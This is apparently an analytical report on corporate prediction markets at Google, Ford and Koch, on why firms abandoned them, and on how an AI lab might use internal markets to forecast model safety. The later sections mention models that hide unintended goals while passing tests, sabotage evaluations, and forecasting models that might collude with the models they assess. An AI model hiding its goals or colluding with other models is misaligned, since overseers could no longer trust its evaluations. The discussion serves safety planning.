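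Cowgill and Zitzewitz also calculated how much weight a company should give the market and its expert forecaster if it used both. At Ford the best combination gave the market 0.67 and the forecaster 0.38, so the forecaster still knew something the traders didn't, and Ford would have done better to combine the two forecasts than to replace the forecaster with the market. At Google and Koch the forecaster's weight was below zero, which makes sense if the traders had already taken into account whatever the forecaster knew.

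The three companies may also make company prediction markets look more accurate than they usually are. *Corporate prediction markets work well, given time* (2015), a post on the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics, points out that the study covers only companies willing to share their data, and that inaccurate markets are unlikely to last long enough for anyone to study them.

### Optimism about deadlines

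None of these comparisons covers project deadlines. The only test for those is whether prices matched what happened, and at Google they didn't. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), an earlier paper on the same data, looked at questions with two possible outcomes, one better for Google than the other. The better outcome traded at an average of 46%, but buying it lost an average of 26 percentage points, as if its true chance had been 20%.

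Google officially advised teams to set quarterly goals that they would meet 65% of the time. Traders were less optimistic, putting the chance at 46%, but teams met only about 20% of the goals.

A market this biased can still improve on the official forecast. Suppose that every price had been 46% and that 20% of the good outcomes had happened. The market's mean squared error would have been 0.2 × 0.54² + 0.8 × 0.46², or about 0.23, compared with 0.36 for a manager who believed the official 65% and 0.16 for one who said 20% every time. Using the market price instead of the official forecast would have closed roughly two thirds of the gap between the official forecast's error and the lowest error possible without knowing anything about individual projects.

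The 2013 draft shows where the optimism was. It scores each contract from +1 for the outcome best for Google to −1 for the worst, and measures how the eventual payout compared with the price. A negative coefficient means that traders overpriced good outcomes:

| Subject | Questions | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project completion | 38 | −0.239 | 0.068 |
| Product quality | 22 | −0.085 | 0.083 |
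| Demand for products | 51 | −0.039 | 0.046 |
| Outside news | 42 | +0.109 | 0.052 |

The fitted equation implies that when a yes-or-no contract on meeting a deadline traded at 50%, the chance of finishing on time was only about 25%, and when it traded at 70%, the chance was about 40%.

The bias for demand and product quality is not statistically significant. The demand estimate is close to zero, but the product quality estimate rests on 22 questions, and its margin of error includes a bias as large as the one for deadlines. A lab could not safely conclude from it that employees judge the quality of their own work without optimism. On outside news the bias went the other way, with traders underpricing events that were good for Google.

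Traders also put somewhat too little probability on the best and worst outcomes. When a question had five possible outcomes, the middle one traded at about 30% but paid out as if its chance had been 18%. Underpricing extreme outcomes is worrying in a market meant to warn of rare and serious failures.

### How the bias changed

Optimism was greater in later trades than in early ones. The first two trades in each contract showed none, but between the 101st and 200th trades, good outcomes were overpriced by about 16 points. Part of this difference may be due to which questions were traded most, because only 46 of the 157 questions had that many trades, and employees may have been more optimistic about those.

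Continued trading reduced overreaction, but it did not correct the optimism that many traders shared. Early traders moved prices too far from an even split between the outcomes, and more than half of that movement was a mistake. After 200 trades, this error had almost disappeared.

The optimism in Google's markets faded over the years. Cowgill and Zitzewitz estimate that good outcomes were overpriced by about 21 points in the earliest markets and underpriced by about 8 points in the last ones, though the final figure is uncertain. This change makes a simple correction risky. An executive who learned in 2005 to subtract 21 points from the price of every good outcome, and was still doing it in late 2007, would have been nearly 30 points too pessimistic.

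Prices improved partly because traders learned and partly because bad traders left. Employees who had made money in the past tended to bet against good outcomes, and they went on to make more. Only 36% of those who traded in one quarter traded again in the next, and the more successful traders were more likely to return. A lab that opened a market for just one important release would get prices set by inexperienced traders.

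Ford's prediction market on new car features never had time to improve. Employees bet on whether focus groups would like ideas such as a built-in vacuum cleaner, and every contract started at 50%. Traders overpriced most features trading below 70%, and features that divided employees appear never to have won enough support from the focus groups. The opening price doesn't fully explain the error, which remained after 100 trades. Cowgill and Zitzewitz could check the market's accuracy for only the first 15 days, because Ford then began paying traders according to the market's own closing price instead of an outside result.

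Ford still used the market to reject the vacuum cleaner and a Ford-branded bicycle carrier. This made some sense, because if a market usually exaggerates how popular features will be, a low price is stronger evidence against a feature than a high price is in its favour. Similarly, if a lab's staff tended to be optimistic about safeguards, a price of 30% for "ready on time" would be alarming, while a price of 80% would be only mildly reassuring.

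The 2013 draft describes an optimism bias at both Google and Ford, while the abstract of the published paper mentions only Google. The evidence for Ford was harder to interpret because anyone betting on a good outcome there had to buy, so statistics cannot separate optimism from a preference for buying over selling. Google's contracts allowed Cowgill and Zitzewitz to separate the two.

Koch's market prices showed almost no bias, although each question attracted only about nine trades. Prices stayed too close to their starting values in the markets on commodities, energy and eurozone politics. Traders also overestimated inflation and unemployment and underestimated the number of Republican victories, but Cowgill and Zitzewitz saw no consistent pattern in these errors. A market can therefore work with few trades, at least when the traders are hand-picked, active and betting on events they cannot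 influence.

### Project insiders and their friends

Cowgill and Zitzewitz used Google's records to identify trades by project insiders (employees who worked on the project a question was about) and by the insiders' friends. Together, the two groups made about 10% of the trades.

Project insiders and their friends both leaned towards the outcome that was good for Google. The estimate is statistically significant for the friends but not for the insiders, whose coefficient of 0.126 has a standard error of 0.099. Insiders bought much more often than they sold. They had no visible advantage from working on the project. One passage in the draft says that they earned lower returns than other people, but the difference was only about 1 point per contract, with a standard error of 5.

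Programmers and engineers in general earned about 9 points more per contract than other employees, and they tended to sell contracts that had become too expensive. Staff at the California headquarters also tended to be pessimistic, though the evidence for that is weaker.

This fits poorly with the usual argument that markets draw out what the people closest to the work know. At Google those people either knew no more than their colleagues or did not bet on what they knew. The best corrections came from employees who understood the technology but had no stake in the project. For a lab's monitoring system, the best corrections would probably come from an engineer in another department who has seen the logging software crash, rather than from the team that promised to deliver the monitor.

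Google's data also show how far such knowledge spreads. Cowgill and colleagues matched trades to the exact location of each employee's desk. People who shared an office held the most similar positions, and the similarity declined with distance along the same floor. Employees on different floors of one building held positions no more similar than those of employees in different cities. Google moved its American staff about once every 90 days, so the researchers could check that the pattern did not arise just because like-minded people chose to sit together.

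Bets by people who share a room are not independent, so a lab would learn more by inviting a few traders from each of several floors than by recruiting an entire team.

### Flattery or genuine hope

To impress their managers, employees may have overpriced bets that projects would meet their deadlines. Google displayed the prices on the home page of its internal website, so a high price was good publicity for a team. The bias was greatest for outcomes that employees controlled, and friends of project insiders showed it too. If employees were trying to impress their managers, the market has the same problem as Prendergast's model of yes men, in which workers report what they think their managers believe.

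Employees did not always bet on the outcome management wanted. Google had failed for six quarters to hire an executive to lead an important new project, and traders had bet heavily against success. A senior executive told a company meeting that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing". Google then changed its plans for the new team and the type of candidate it was looking for, and made the hire that quarter.

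There is stronger evidence that the optimism was sincere than that employees were trying to impress managers. New employees were more optimistic than experienced ones, especially about demand and deadlines. Most of the new employees had come straight from university and may have mistaken a company goal for a forecast. The bias also disappeared between 2005 and 2007, though employees had no obvious reason to stop wanting to impress managers.

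Changes in Google's share price provide a clearer test of why employees were too optimistic. After the shares rose 2%, about the size of an ordinary daily movement, the prices of good outcomes were 3 or 4 percentage points higher than on an average day. Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared prices with the eventual payouts and found that this extra optimism was a mistake rather than a justified response to good news about Google. It also disappeared within about two days. A good mood might well explain this pattern, whereas employees trying to impress a manager would have little reason to try harder for a day after the shares rose.

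Cowgill and Zitzewitz conclude that strategy, overconfidence, mood and inexperience all contributed to the optimism. That seems right for Google, but the balance could differ elsewhere. If a lab announced that a price below 60% would stop a release, employees with shares or a bonus at stake would have a much stronger reason to push the price up than anyone at Google had. Practice and feedback help people who are sincerely too optimistic, but they will not stop a manager who is deliberately inflating a price.

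### Private and public information

Koch's market was the best calibrated of these and relied least on private knowledge. Its traders forecast unemployment, commodity prices and elections, for which statistics and polls are public. The clearest failures were the markets on Google's deadlines and Ford's features, which depended much more on what employees knew or believed about their own company. This pattern is only suggestive, because Koch's market also ran longest, had the most active traders and covered events that its employees could not control.

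Chen and Plott make a similar distinction when they compare Hewlett-Packard with the Iowa Electronic Markets, a public exchange for betting on elections. Iowa traders may know only what is in the newspapers, so an accurate price may show only that the market summarizes polls well. At Hewlett-Packard, Chen and Plott chose traders from different parts of the business because each was likely to know something different, such as a big customer's plans or a coming price change. The traders had no public summary to rely on and did not see the official forecast until the market had closed. The Hewlett-Packard trial is therefore better evidence on whether markets can gather private knowledge than Koch's much longer record, even though it produced only 12 forecasts.

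Laboratory experiments can test more directly whether a market combines what traders know, because the researchers hand out the private clues and can calculate the price that would reflect all of them. Chen and Plott cite experiments from the 1980s in which markets did combine the clues, more reliably when people traded a separate contract on each outcome than when they traded a single contract whose payout rose with the result. In other experiments, prices failed to reflect traders' information or were misleading, for example when traders copied each other instead of using their own clues. Ford used a single contract with a rising payout for its sales forecasts and still did well, so the design that was less reliable in the laboratory can work in a company.

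Prediction markets had particular difficulty with small groups. In *Forecasting Uncertain Events with Small Groups*, Chen, Fine and Huberman (2001) ran experiments in which they knew the true probability of each event. They first measured how willing each participant was to take risks, then used this to adjust and combine the individual predictions. The combined prediction was far more accurate than the market's, and also beat the best individual's. Market prices may have reflected how much people liked to gamble as well as what they believed. In experiments by Healy and colleagues (2010), an iterated poll beat the double auction, which supports the same concern.

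A market can also contain the right information without helping the person in charge. Dianat and Siemroth (2021), in *Improving decisions with market information*, compared two market designs in which workers with private information about a project could trade, and a manager without that information had to decide what to do. The design that should have been better in theory led to worse decisions until the researchers advised participants on how the market was supposed to work. With that advice, decisions improved and the two designs did about equally well. Hewlett-Packard's traders had received 15 to 20 minutes of individual instruction, which may have mattered more than it seemed.

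Experiments of this kind may underrate markets in one respect. *Aggregation mechanisms for crowd predictions* notes that a market can both combine what people already know and encourage them to find out more, but its experiment excludes the second effect in order to measure the first. In a real company, an engineer who hopes to win a bet might read the crash log, and an experiment that hands out clues cannot measure how often that would happen.

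No market design helps if nobody who can trade knows the important facts. Strumpf notes that markets have done poorly at predicting the decisions of secretive government committees because the traders had no access to the information that mattered. Chen and Plott write, "If the participants know nothing, the mechanism will produce nothing." If a lab restricted its dangerous-capability results to a dozen people and barred them from trading, the market price would be based on rumours, however many other employees took part.

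## Why companies closed or restricted their prediction markets

Some companies' prediction markets closed despite a good forecasting record. In the 2013 draft of their study, Cowgill and Zitzewitz mention four companies where senior managers asked for an internal market to be closed or to cover less after it forecast problems with a project. One of those projects later became a public debacle, which they could not name but expected most readers to have heard of.

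These four cases are the best evidence that executives close markets to avoid bad news, but they take up only a few lines of the draft. The abstract of Cowgill and Zitzewitz's published 2015 version mentions only that businesses have been slow to adopt prediction markets. The draft doesn't state what reasons the managers gave, how many of the four markets closed completely, or whether the other three forecasts proved right.

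A closure that followed a gloomy forecast wasn't necessarily caused by it, either. Google advised its teams to set quarterly goals they would miss about a third of the time, and a market covering many such goals will soon forecast that one will be missed. Most companies also gave up their markets after a short time, so some closures would follow a gloomy forecast by coincidence. Coincidence is less likely in these four cases because the request came from senior management. But more than a hundred companies had run internal markets by 2009, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz don't count the executives who saw a bad forecast and left the market alone.

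### Blame, morale and inside information

Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest three reasons why top managers might want less information about an important project. One is that people, including chief executives, prefer a noisy measure of their performance when they expect to do badly. If a vice-president promises a product for September and it fails, he or she can blame a supplier or a weak economy when there is no prediction market. A market price of 25% from the previous June would show that employees had expected the failure before either problem arose.

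Another possibility is that the leaders already knew about the problems, so the market mainly informed everyone else. Employees who learn that their project is likely to fail may work less hard on it or start looking for other jobs. Companies can also profit from their employees' overconfidence. Cowgill and Zitzewitz cite two studies in which overconfidence lowered employers' costs, one by leading truck drivers to choose more training and the other by leading employees to choose pay that depended more steeply on results. A market that corrected this overconfidence would end those savings.

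The last reason is legal. A forecast that a major project is about to fail may count as inside information. The company would then have to stop employees from trading its shares or tell shareholders early. Google ran no markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as revenue from advertising auctions.

These motives would lead to different decisions. An executive trying to avoid blame would object to the market even if only the board could see the price. Someone worried about morale could keep the market and hide the price from most staff, while someone worried about securities law could restrict trading to a few people who agreed not to deal in the company's shares. So it would help to know which of the four companies closed their markets and which only limited them. If morale was the motive, leadership lost little information by closing the market, but employees could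 no longer see that others shared their doubts.

The Google executive who joked about the market's harsh odds on a hiring goal changed the plans for the new team and left the market alone. Bad news about that goal may have been easier to accept because Google had already missed it for six quarters, so colleagues could already see what the market showed. By contrast, the project that became a debacle had not yet failed publicly when the market forecast trouble.

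It is also unclear whether the market caused the change of plan at Google. After six failures, an executive might have looked into the problem anyway. Cowgill and Zitzewitz had hoped to choose at random which of Google's goals got a market, to test whether markets affect results. They dropped the idea after calculating that Google had too few suitable goals to detect anything but an implausibly large effect. They expect the same problem at many other companies.

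### Google's two markets

Cowgill and other Google employees started the company's first market, Prophit, in their "20% time", working hours that Google let staff spend on side projects. The market was meant to collect information and to remind employees which goals management cared about. Its founders hoped to cover every company-wide quarterly goal and managed more than 60%. Some projects were too secret for a market open to the whole company.

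Google could not launch Prophit to the public because of the legal and political difficulties around online gambling, according to an abstract of *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (2024), a history by the software engineer Dan Schwarz. Inside the company, securities law ruled out many of the most useful questions, such as whether an acquisition would go through, Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, said in an interview quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*.

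Astral Codex Ten reports that Prophit wound down because its founders left and nobody really knew what to do with it. Yagudin and colleagues also link its end to the departure of its main advocates. The date is less certain. Schwarz and Taylor (2021) write in *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud* that Google's first market ran from 2005 to 2007, which fits the trading data that Cowgill and Zitzewitz analysed. The abstract of Schwarz's later history gives 2011 as the year Google abandoned the project. Cowgill worked at Google until 2009, so if trading stopped in 2007, at least one founder was still there and departures can't fully explain why the market closed.

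Schwarz created Google's second market, Gleangen, in 2020, when the pandemic had made ordinary planning difficult. A small team built it in less than a year. By December 2021, over 10,000 employees had made more than 175,000 predictions, according to Schwarz and Taylor, on subjects such as Covid-19, engineering milestones and new technology. Traders used play money and competed for places on a leaderboard, and the most successful could gain more influence over the consensus forecast. Any employee could propose a question, and moderators corrected badly written ones.

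Gleangen attracted far more people than Prophit, but it seems to have had little influence on management. The Google employees who spoke to Astral Codex Ten had seen no evidence that executives paid much attention to its forecasts when making decisions. Employees seemed to use it most to guess when they would have to return to the office. According to the abstract of Schwarz's history, Gleangen had trouble turning forecasts into something decision-makers could act on.

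In Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026), Schwarz still describes Gleangen, the market he created in 2020, as Google's "current" one. He left Google in 2022, so he may not know its status first-hand. If he is right, Gleangen has kept running for about four years since he left, which suggests that a market can continue without its founder even if executives were never persuaded to use it.

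### Hewlett-Packard and the intelligence agencies

Hewlett-Packard ran its sales markets with academics from the California Institute of Technology. The company apparently stopped using the markets when the collaboration ended, according to Yagudin and colleagues, who mention no objection from its managers. It may not have noticed much benefit, since the markets' forecasts were only slightly more accurate than the official ones. Yagudin and colleagues suggest that companies drop the method after a trial because even a 20% improvement in decisions might be too small to notice.

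The US intelligence agencies also had an internal market, the Intelligence Community Prediction Market. Michael Story, who worked on the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, discusses it in *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments* and cites a paper that gives three main reasons why large intelligence organisations have not adopted such systems: bureaucratic politics, decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and ignorance of how accurate the forecasts can be. Story suspects that forecasters like this list because it puts the blame on everyone else.

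An intelligence agency has no share price to protect, so securities law can't explain its reluctance. According to Asterisk, the early forecasting experiments for the agencies dealt with geopolitical risks, and a forecast about a foreign crisis doesn't reveal that a particular manager's project is failing. It can still embarrass the analysts who assess that crisis, so internal politics could matter in a different way. But Asterisk describes all the trials by American and British intelligence as small, so it's hard to tell whether officials resisted the markets or never had much reason to consult them.

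### Hanson's explanation

Hanson mostly blames politics. As Yagudin and colleagues summarise his view, prediction markets expose hypocrisy and take away excuses, both of which are common in organisations. They compare a market to a very direct, socially awkward person who is often right but gets shut out by coworkers because he or she is bad at building coalitions.

On this view, an accurate market may be less welcome than a poor one. When the economist Alex Tabarrok wrote that corporate prediction markets worked well, Hanson replied that it depends on what "worked" means, because the companies had discontinued them (reported on the blog Information Transfer Economics, 2015). In his Overcoming Bias post *Morale Markets vs Decision Markets*, Hanson distinguishes markets that inform important decisions from "morale markets", which offer weak incentives and fun topics. Managers tolerate morale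 markets because they want to join a fad, follow the mood of the staff or let people feel heard. Hanson puts Google's market in this group.

That classification makes Prophit a poor example of executives suppressing the truth. If its forecasts mostly did not affect important decisions, executives had little reason to close it, and it could lapse when its organisers lost interest. The hiring goal is an exception. The four unnamed companies fit Hanson's explanation better, since senior managers there intervened.

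### The case that markets aren't worth the trouble

Yagudin and colleagues are much more confident that companies fail to adopt prediction markets than about why. They accept that politics plays a part, but they also stress the work of maintaining clumsy software, recruiting forecasters, settling disputes and continually writing questions that bear on a decision. They argue that academics have exaggerated the benefits, partly because researchers who lose interest in prediction markets seldom publish their reasons. They advised Upstart against setting up an internal market, except perhaps for limited purposes.

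An accurate forecast can be worthless if it doesn't change what a company does. Suppose launching a faulty product would cost $10 million and delaying the launch to fix it would cost $1 million. The company should delay if the chance of a fault is above 10%, and managers now put it at 5%. If the market price will be either 2% or 8%, the company will launch in both cases, so the forecast is worth nothing. But suppose there is a one-in-six chance that the price will be 20%, and it will otherwise be 2%. At 20%, the company would delay, spending $1 million to avoid an expected loss of $2 million. The one-in-six chance of that $1 million net saving makes the forecast worth about $167,000 before the price is known.

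Story says that an internal market or tournament normally costs at least six figures, so the company in the example would roughly break even with one such question and do well with several. His main doubt is whether organisers can find such questions. Players want short, clear questions with firm rules for settling them, such as whether North Korea will test a missile of a certain range by a certain date. Leaders want to know how worried they should be about North Korea and what they should do. Projects meant to serve both groups often serve neither well.

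Schwarz, who is more sympathetic to prediction markets, agrees that questions are a major bottleneck. In *Behind the scenes*, Collier's interview with him, he says that most poor questions are too trivial, because every good forecaster reaches the same answer after half an hour of research. On a good question, forecasters keep changing their minds as they learn more.

Story also objects that someone must suspect a problem before they can write a question about it, so a market doesn't reveal dangers that nobody has considered. Gleangen's rule that anyone may propose a question partly solves this. An engineer who asks whether a particular logging system will fail tells colleagues where to look, even if nobody trades.

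Story adds that most people dislike forecasting, which is a bigger problem for small organisations. A firm of 100,000 may need only its 100 or so keenest forecasters, but at the same rate a lab with 5,000 employees would have five. Story has a commercial interest in this argument because his organisation, the Swift Centre, offers panels of experienced forecasters who answer related questions and explain their reasoning.

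### How the explanations fit the cases

Companies readily pay for statistical forecasts, which seems to count against Hanson, because executives who feared accurate forecasts would be unlikely to buy them. Ford had long employed experts to forecast sales, and Yagudin and colleagues note that advances in data science have given prediction markets much stronger competition than they had twenty years ago.

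But a statistical sales forecast threatens an executive less than a market on the executive's own project does. The people who commission the forecast can usually control who sees it. Ford kept its official forecasts from nearly everyone who traded in its market, while Google displayed its market prices to the entire company. A statistical forecast also relies mostly on past sales and doesn't reveal what employees think of their boss's plan. So the popularity of statistical forecasting is good evidence that executives don't object to accuracy in general, but they may still object to forecasts that publicly cast doubt on their own projects.

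Embarrassment does not seem to have been the only problem. Koch's market should have largely avoided it, because its questions were almost all about outside events. The market lasted longer than Google's first market or Ford's, with nearly five years of trades in the data that Cowgill and Zitzewitz analysed, but Hanson's remark implies that Koch had given it up by 2015. The remark, as Information Transfer Economics relays it, includes no reasons, so cost, boredom and a change of staff are all possible.

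Koch is also a counterexample to Story's claim that most people dislike forecasting. Almost everyone it invited took part, although the only reward was recognition. Google had more trouble keeping its traders interested. Participation may depend less on company size than on whether managers choose suitable people and treat forecasting as part of the job. Koch's organiser hoped trading would teach colleagues to think in probabilities and confront their mistakes. This is similar to Story's view that organisations learn more about their people than about the future from forecasting projects.

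A chief executive who dislikes the forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, can't shut it down as they could an internal market. Schwarz, its former chief technology officer, writes in Asterisk that it has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts in more than ten years, with minimal effect on institutions. Most organisations could consult a forecast about health or technology without exposing their own managers. That they seldom do supports the view that probabilities are hard to use in decisions, but it doesn't show how they would treat forecasts based on their employees' private knowledge.

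Yagudin and colleagues add that if prediction markets were highly useful, employees changing jobs would have spread the news, and companies would have adopted them widely. This is a strong argument against the idea that some company has a hugely successful market that nobody else knows about. It is a weaker argument against Hanson's account, in which a market can benefit the company as a whole while hurting the managers who decide whether to keep it. Those managers would still reject markets even if employees spread the news widely.

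Politics and low value are also hard to separate because politics can make a market less valuable. If managers allow only harmless questions, the answers won't help with important decisions. An outsider will then see a market that takes up employees' time and is ignored by executives, as Yagudin and colleagues would predict. Gleangen fits this description, but it would also fit if its organisers had been free to ask anything and had struggled to write useful questions.

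Several companies could help separate the two explanations by running an experiment with markets on the same kinds of project, showing prices to all employees in some divisions and only to leadership in others. If executives closed mainly the markets whose prices everyone could see, public embarrassment or morale would be the likely reason. If both types ended at the same rate, cost and low value would become more plausible, although executives who feared blame from their board might close both.

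Story himself recommends forecasting markets or tournaments in one situation that resembles the four closures. He thinks they can be useful where people have strong incentives to lie, or where emotion has led them to believe something false. Penalties for wrong forecasts deter deliberate liars from the start and gradually drive out people who are sincerely mistaken. Employees who report on a senior manager's favourite project often have such incentives to lie. A market on that project may therefore be worth running, but the manager also has a strong reason to close it.

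## Whether a market could forecast safety problems in an AI model

There is no public evidence that any frontier AI lab runs an internal prediction market or forecasting contest on the safety of its models. Google comes closest. It has had two company-wide markets, but published accounts describe bets on deadlines, products and the pandemic, not on the dangers of a model. As recently as June 2026, the economist Abaluck wrote only that labs "could" run internal markets, with seed money that employees would have to trade (*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, 2026).

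Outsiders already forecast what labs will do about safety. On 10 October 2026, traders on Polymarket put a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training by the end of the month (24/7 Wall St., *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month*, 2026). On Metaculus, 41 forecasters gave a 10% chance that the chief executive of OpenAI, Meta or Alphabet would pledge limits on AI autonomy before 2027. But these questions are about what executives will announce. To use an engineer's knowledge that a filter is fragile, a market would need a question about that filter.

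### Three questions that settle and one that doesn't

A lab could ask its staff, for example:

1. Will the outside evaluator, with the biology filter switched on, get the model to answer at least 8 of 10 forbidden questions within 30 days and 200 hours of work?
2. When the evaluation team reruns its sabotage test on 15 March, using February's prompts and number of attempts, will the model score above 20%?
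3. On 30 April, will the incident log show at least one event from March that the security team rated "serious"?

Someone can look up the answer to each question within weeks. This meets the first of four conditions for a workable contract. Empiricrafting's *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* sets out these conditions in proposing public markets on the economic effects of AI. The other three are that the underlying data stay the same over the life of the contract, that traders can't easily game the result, and that enough people care to trade.

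Stable data are harder to find inside a lab. Empiricrafting rules out contracts that depend on one company's voluntary disclosures, and nearly every safety question inside a lab depends on the lab's own records. The lab might update the filter in the second week or rewrite its severity scale in mid-March, so the organisers have to specify which version of each they mean. They also need the 200-hour limit, because without it the price would partly reflect how hard traders expect the evaluator to try.

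People are most afraid that the model is secretly misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend and hides them. A market on whether this is true would never pay out, because a model that passes every test may be safe or may just be good at passing tests. The organisers could instead ask whether an audit will find hidden goals by 30 June, but then the price also depends on the auditors' skill. If there is a 20% chance that the model has hidden goals, and the audit would find them a quarter of the time if they exist and never raises a false alarm, the right price is 5%. An executive who took that price for the chance of misalignment would underestimate the risk by a factor of four.

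### A hundred questions and no events

In Abaluck's sample forecast about catastrophe, OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards. Forecasters then estimate the chance that an AI-assisted biological incident will kill at least 1 million people by 1 June 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial cause. The dates and death toll are precise, but a referee would still have to decide what caused the incident. Empiricrafting rejects contracts on causes because nobody can observe causes. Traders also have little reason to care about winning a bet on catastrophe. A forum comment, *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?*, asks how a market would work at all if its traders took extinction seriously.

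Even far milder events are too rare to show whether a market forecasts well. If each question has a true 1% chance of a serious incident, the probability that 100 independent questions produce none is 0.99^100, or about 37%. In that case, a market that priced every question at zero would have a better record than a perfectly calibrated market that priced them all at 1%.

A run of questions without an event also rules out little. After 100 such questions, the lab can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 questions without an event, or nearly six years at one a week. If the market priced every question at 1% when the true rate was 3%, leadership would see a third of the real risk. There would still be about a 42% chance of two or fewer events in 100 questions, which would raise little suspicion. One flaw can cause several incidents,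 so questions about one model aren't independent and provide weaker evidence than these figures imply.

Traders also earn little for making small corrections to low probabilities. With the logarithmic market maker and b set at 100, an engineer who correctly raises a price from 50% to 80% can expect to gain about 19 credits, but one who correctly raises it from 1% to 3% can expect only 1.3. The second engineer has little incentive to trade, even though she has found that the danger is three times what her colleagues think. If her evidence justified raising the price to 10%, her expected gain would be about 14 credits.

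Abaluck would add more frequent "validation events", such as release dates, the benchmark scores of unreleased models and security incidents short of disaster. A lab that asked forty questions a quarter about events with a 20% to 80% chance of happening would soon learn how accurate its traders were on those subjects. That accuracy may not carry over to other subjects. Google's traders were roughly right about demand for products but far too optimistic about deadlines, though both were ordinary company questions. A good record on benchmark scores is some reason to trust a market's 2% estimate for a serious breach, but it can't rule out that the right figure is 6%.

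### When the warning prevents the event

A forecast can also be wrong because leaders act on it. Suppose the outside evaluator has a 40% chance of breaking the filter, and leaders will delay the release and repair the filter whenever the price is above 20%. If the price is 40%, leaders repair the filter, which lowers the chance to 5%. If traders foresee the repair and sell until the price is 5%, leaders do nothing and the chance stays at 40%.

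Any price other than 20% is wrong, so the market could settle only at 20%, and only if traders expected leaders to make the repair about 57% of the time. That price would only reflect the threshold leaders had set themselves, so they would learn nothing about the filter from it.

The market can also penalize the engineer who gave the warning. If she raises the price from 10% to 40% and leaders fix the filter, she will probably lose about 41 credits even though she was right. After ten such episodes, the market's record will show ten forecasts of 40% and most likely no breaks, so someone will propose ignoring its forecasts.

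The organisers can avoid most of this by asking about a frozen copy. The lab saves the model and the filter as they were when trading opened, and the evaluator attacks the saved copy even if leaders have since repaired the real one. The engineer then gets paid for a good warning whatever leaders do with it, though the evaluator has to spend some time breaking software that nobody will release. Freezing also works for the repeated sabotage test. It does not work for the incident log, because incidents depend on how people use the model, and a lab can hardly give its staff a version it believes is dangerous in order to settle a bet.

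### Bets that count only if the lab releases the model

For incidents, the organisers could use a conditional market. Staff would bet on whether a serious incident will follow within a month if the lab releases the model by 1 June. If the lab doesn't release it by then, the market voids all trades and returns everyone's credits, so the engineer no longer loses by persuading leaders to wait, but she doesn't gain either. If traders think there is only a 25% chance of release, an expected gain of 19 credits shrinks to about 5, so the expected reward for a warning is smallest for the models that seem most likely to be held back.

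The price also has a subtler fault, because labs don't choose at random which models to release. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having a hidden flaw. A flawed model has a 50% chance of causing a serious incident, and a sound one has a 5% chance. Releasing the model without further checks would carry a 14% chance of a serious incident. But the lab plans a final test that catches 80% of flawed models and never fails a sound one, and leaders will cancel the release if the model fails. Among models that pass, fewer than 5% are flawed, and the chance of a serious incident is about 7%.

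So 7% is the correct price, but it is safe to use only while the lab runs the test. An executive who saw the 7% and skipped the final test as an unnecessary delay would nearly double the risk. Selection can also distort the price in the other direction. If the lab tends to rush releases just after a competitor releases a model, the price includes the effects of rushing and overstates the danger of an unhurried release.

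Abaluck's proposed forecasts assume that a lab continues with its current plans, but leaders and regulators would rather know how much each possible remedy would reduce the risk. Abaluck accepts that forecasts for each remedy matter more for decisions, but thinks they would depend heavily on the remedy's details. A forecast based on current plans can show that the lab needs to act, but not which remedy it should choose.

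Deciding by lottery would remove the distortion, because the result wouldn't depend on what leaders know. A lab shouldn't decide whether to release a dangerous model this way, but it could use lotteries for small choices, such as which of two departments gets a new monitor first, and learn from those how distorted its conditional prices usually are.

### Traders who can settle their own bets

People who might trade on any of the three sample questions can also influence its result. An engineer who has bet that the filter will fail could secretly give the evaluator a working attack. That might even help the lab if the attack is real and the engineer would otherwise have kept quiet about it.

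The sabotage test is similar. A researcher who has bet on a high score has a reason to look for better ways to draw out the model's abilities. Labs want that work, given that Anthropic once found its own evaluations lacking in basic elicitation. Under a contract that fixes February's prompts, the work wouldn't count. A contract that allowed new prompts would reward it, but would also reward a colleague who had bet on a low score and withheld a good prompt.

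Bets settled by incident logs create the worst incentives. Someone who has bet on "no" gains if an incident goes unreported, but the market is meant to uncover unreported problems. At a minimum, the people who rate incidents shouldn't trade, and the referee should search for incidents that nobody logged. Traders seem unlikely to cause an incident deliberately, because few people would risk their jobs for play money and a small prize.

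### Secrecy and the share price

The wording of a question alone can reveal a secret. Anyone who sees a contract on whether a code-named model will exceed a threshold for helping to make biological weapons learns that the model exists and that somebody is worried. The lab can limit trading to cleared staff, but then it loses whatever engineers in other departments know.

Abaluck would instead get round this by letting AI models do most of the forecasting. They would run on a closed network with read-only access to a lab's code, training runs and research notes, and would release only probabilities and a sealed record for regulators. When Abaluck wrote, the best language models forecast about as well as the median public participant in forecasting exercises, and worse than people with proven records. They have presumably improved since. However good they become, they can read only what someone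 has written down, which excludes a worry that an engineer has never mentioned. The forecasting models might also collude with the models they assess, so Abaluck would use several from different developers and hide their identities from the labs.

Securities law gives a company another reason to keep its market small. Hanson (2007) explained in *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets* that these markets are useful partly because nobody has to know in advance who holds the relevant knowledge, so it makes sense to let all employees trade. But if the market covers important decisions, everyone who can see the prices becomes an insider and must be careful about trading the company's shares. Managers have cited insider-trading rules as one reason to keep markets away from the most valuable topics, as Google did with its most price-sensitive goals.

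Anthropic now faces this problem directly, since its shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026, according to Bercea's *Anthropic IPO*. A lab would find it hard to exclude the sensitive questions, as Google did. A safeguard's test result can determine when a model goes on sale, so the questions most useful for safety are often the ones investors would most like answered. The information can also matter to other companies' shareholders. 24/7 Wall St. described a pause in Anthropic's training as a risk to chip and data-centre suppliers.

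Hanson offered four ways out:

- Let each company set its own rules on insider trading, which Hanson favoured but thought politically infeasible.
- Make well-informed people announce each share trade in advance, perhaps by an hour, before trading with anyone less informed.
- Where public markets offer many different bets about a company, let insiders make any combination that should leave its share price unchanged.
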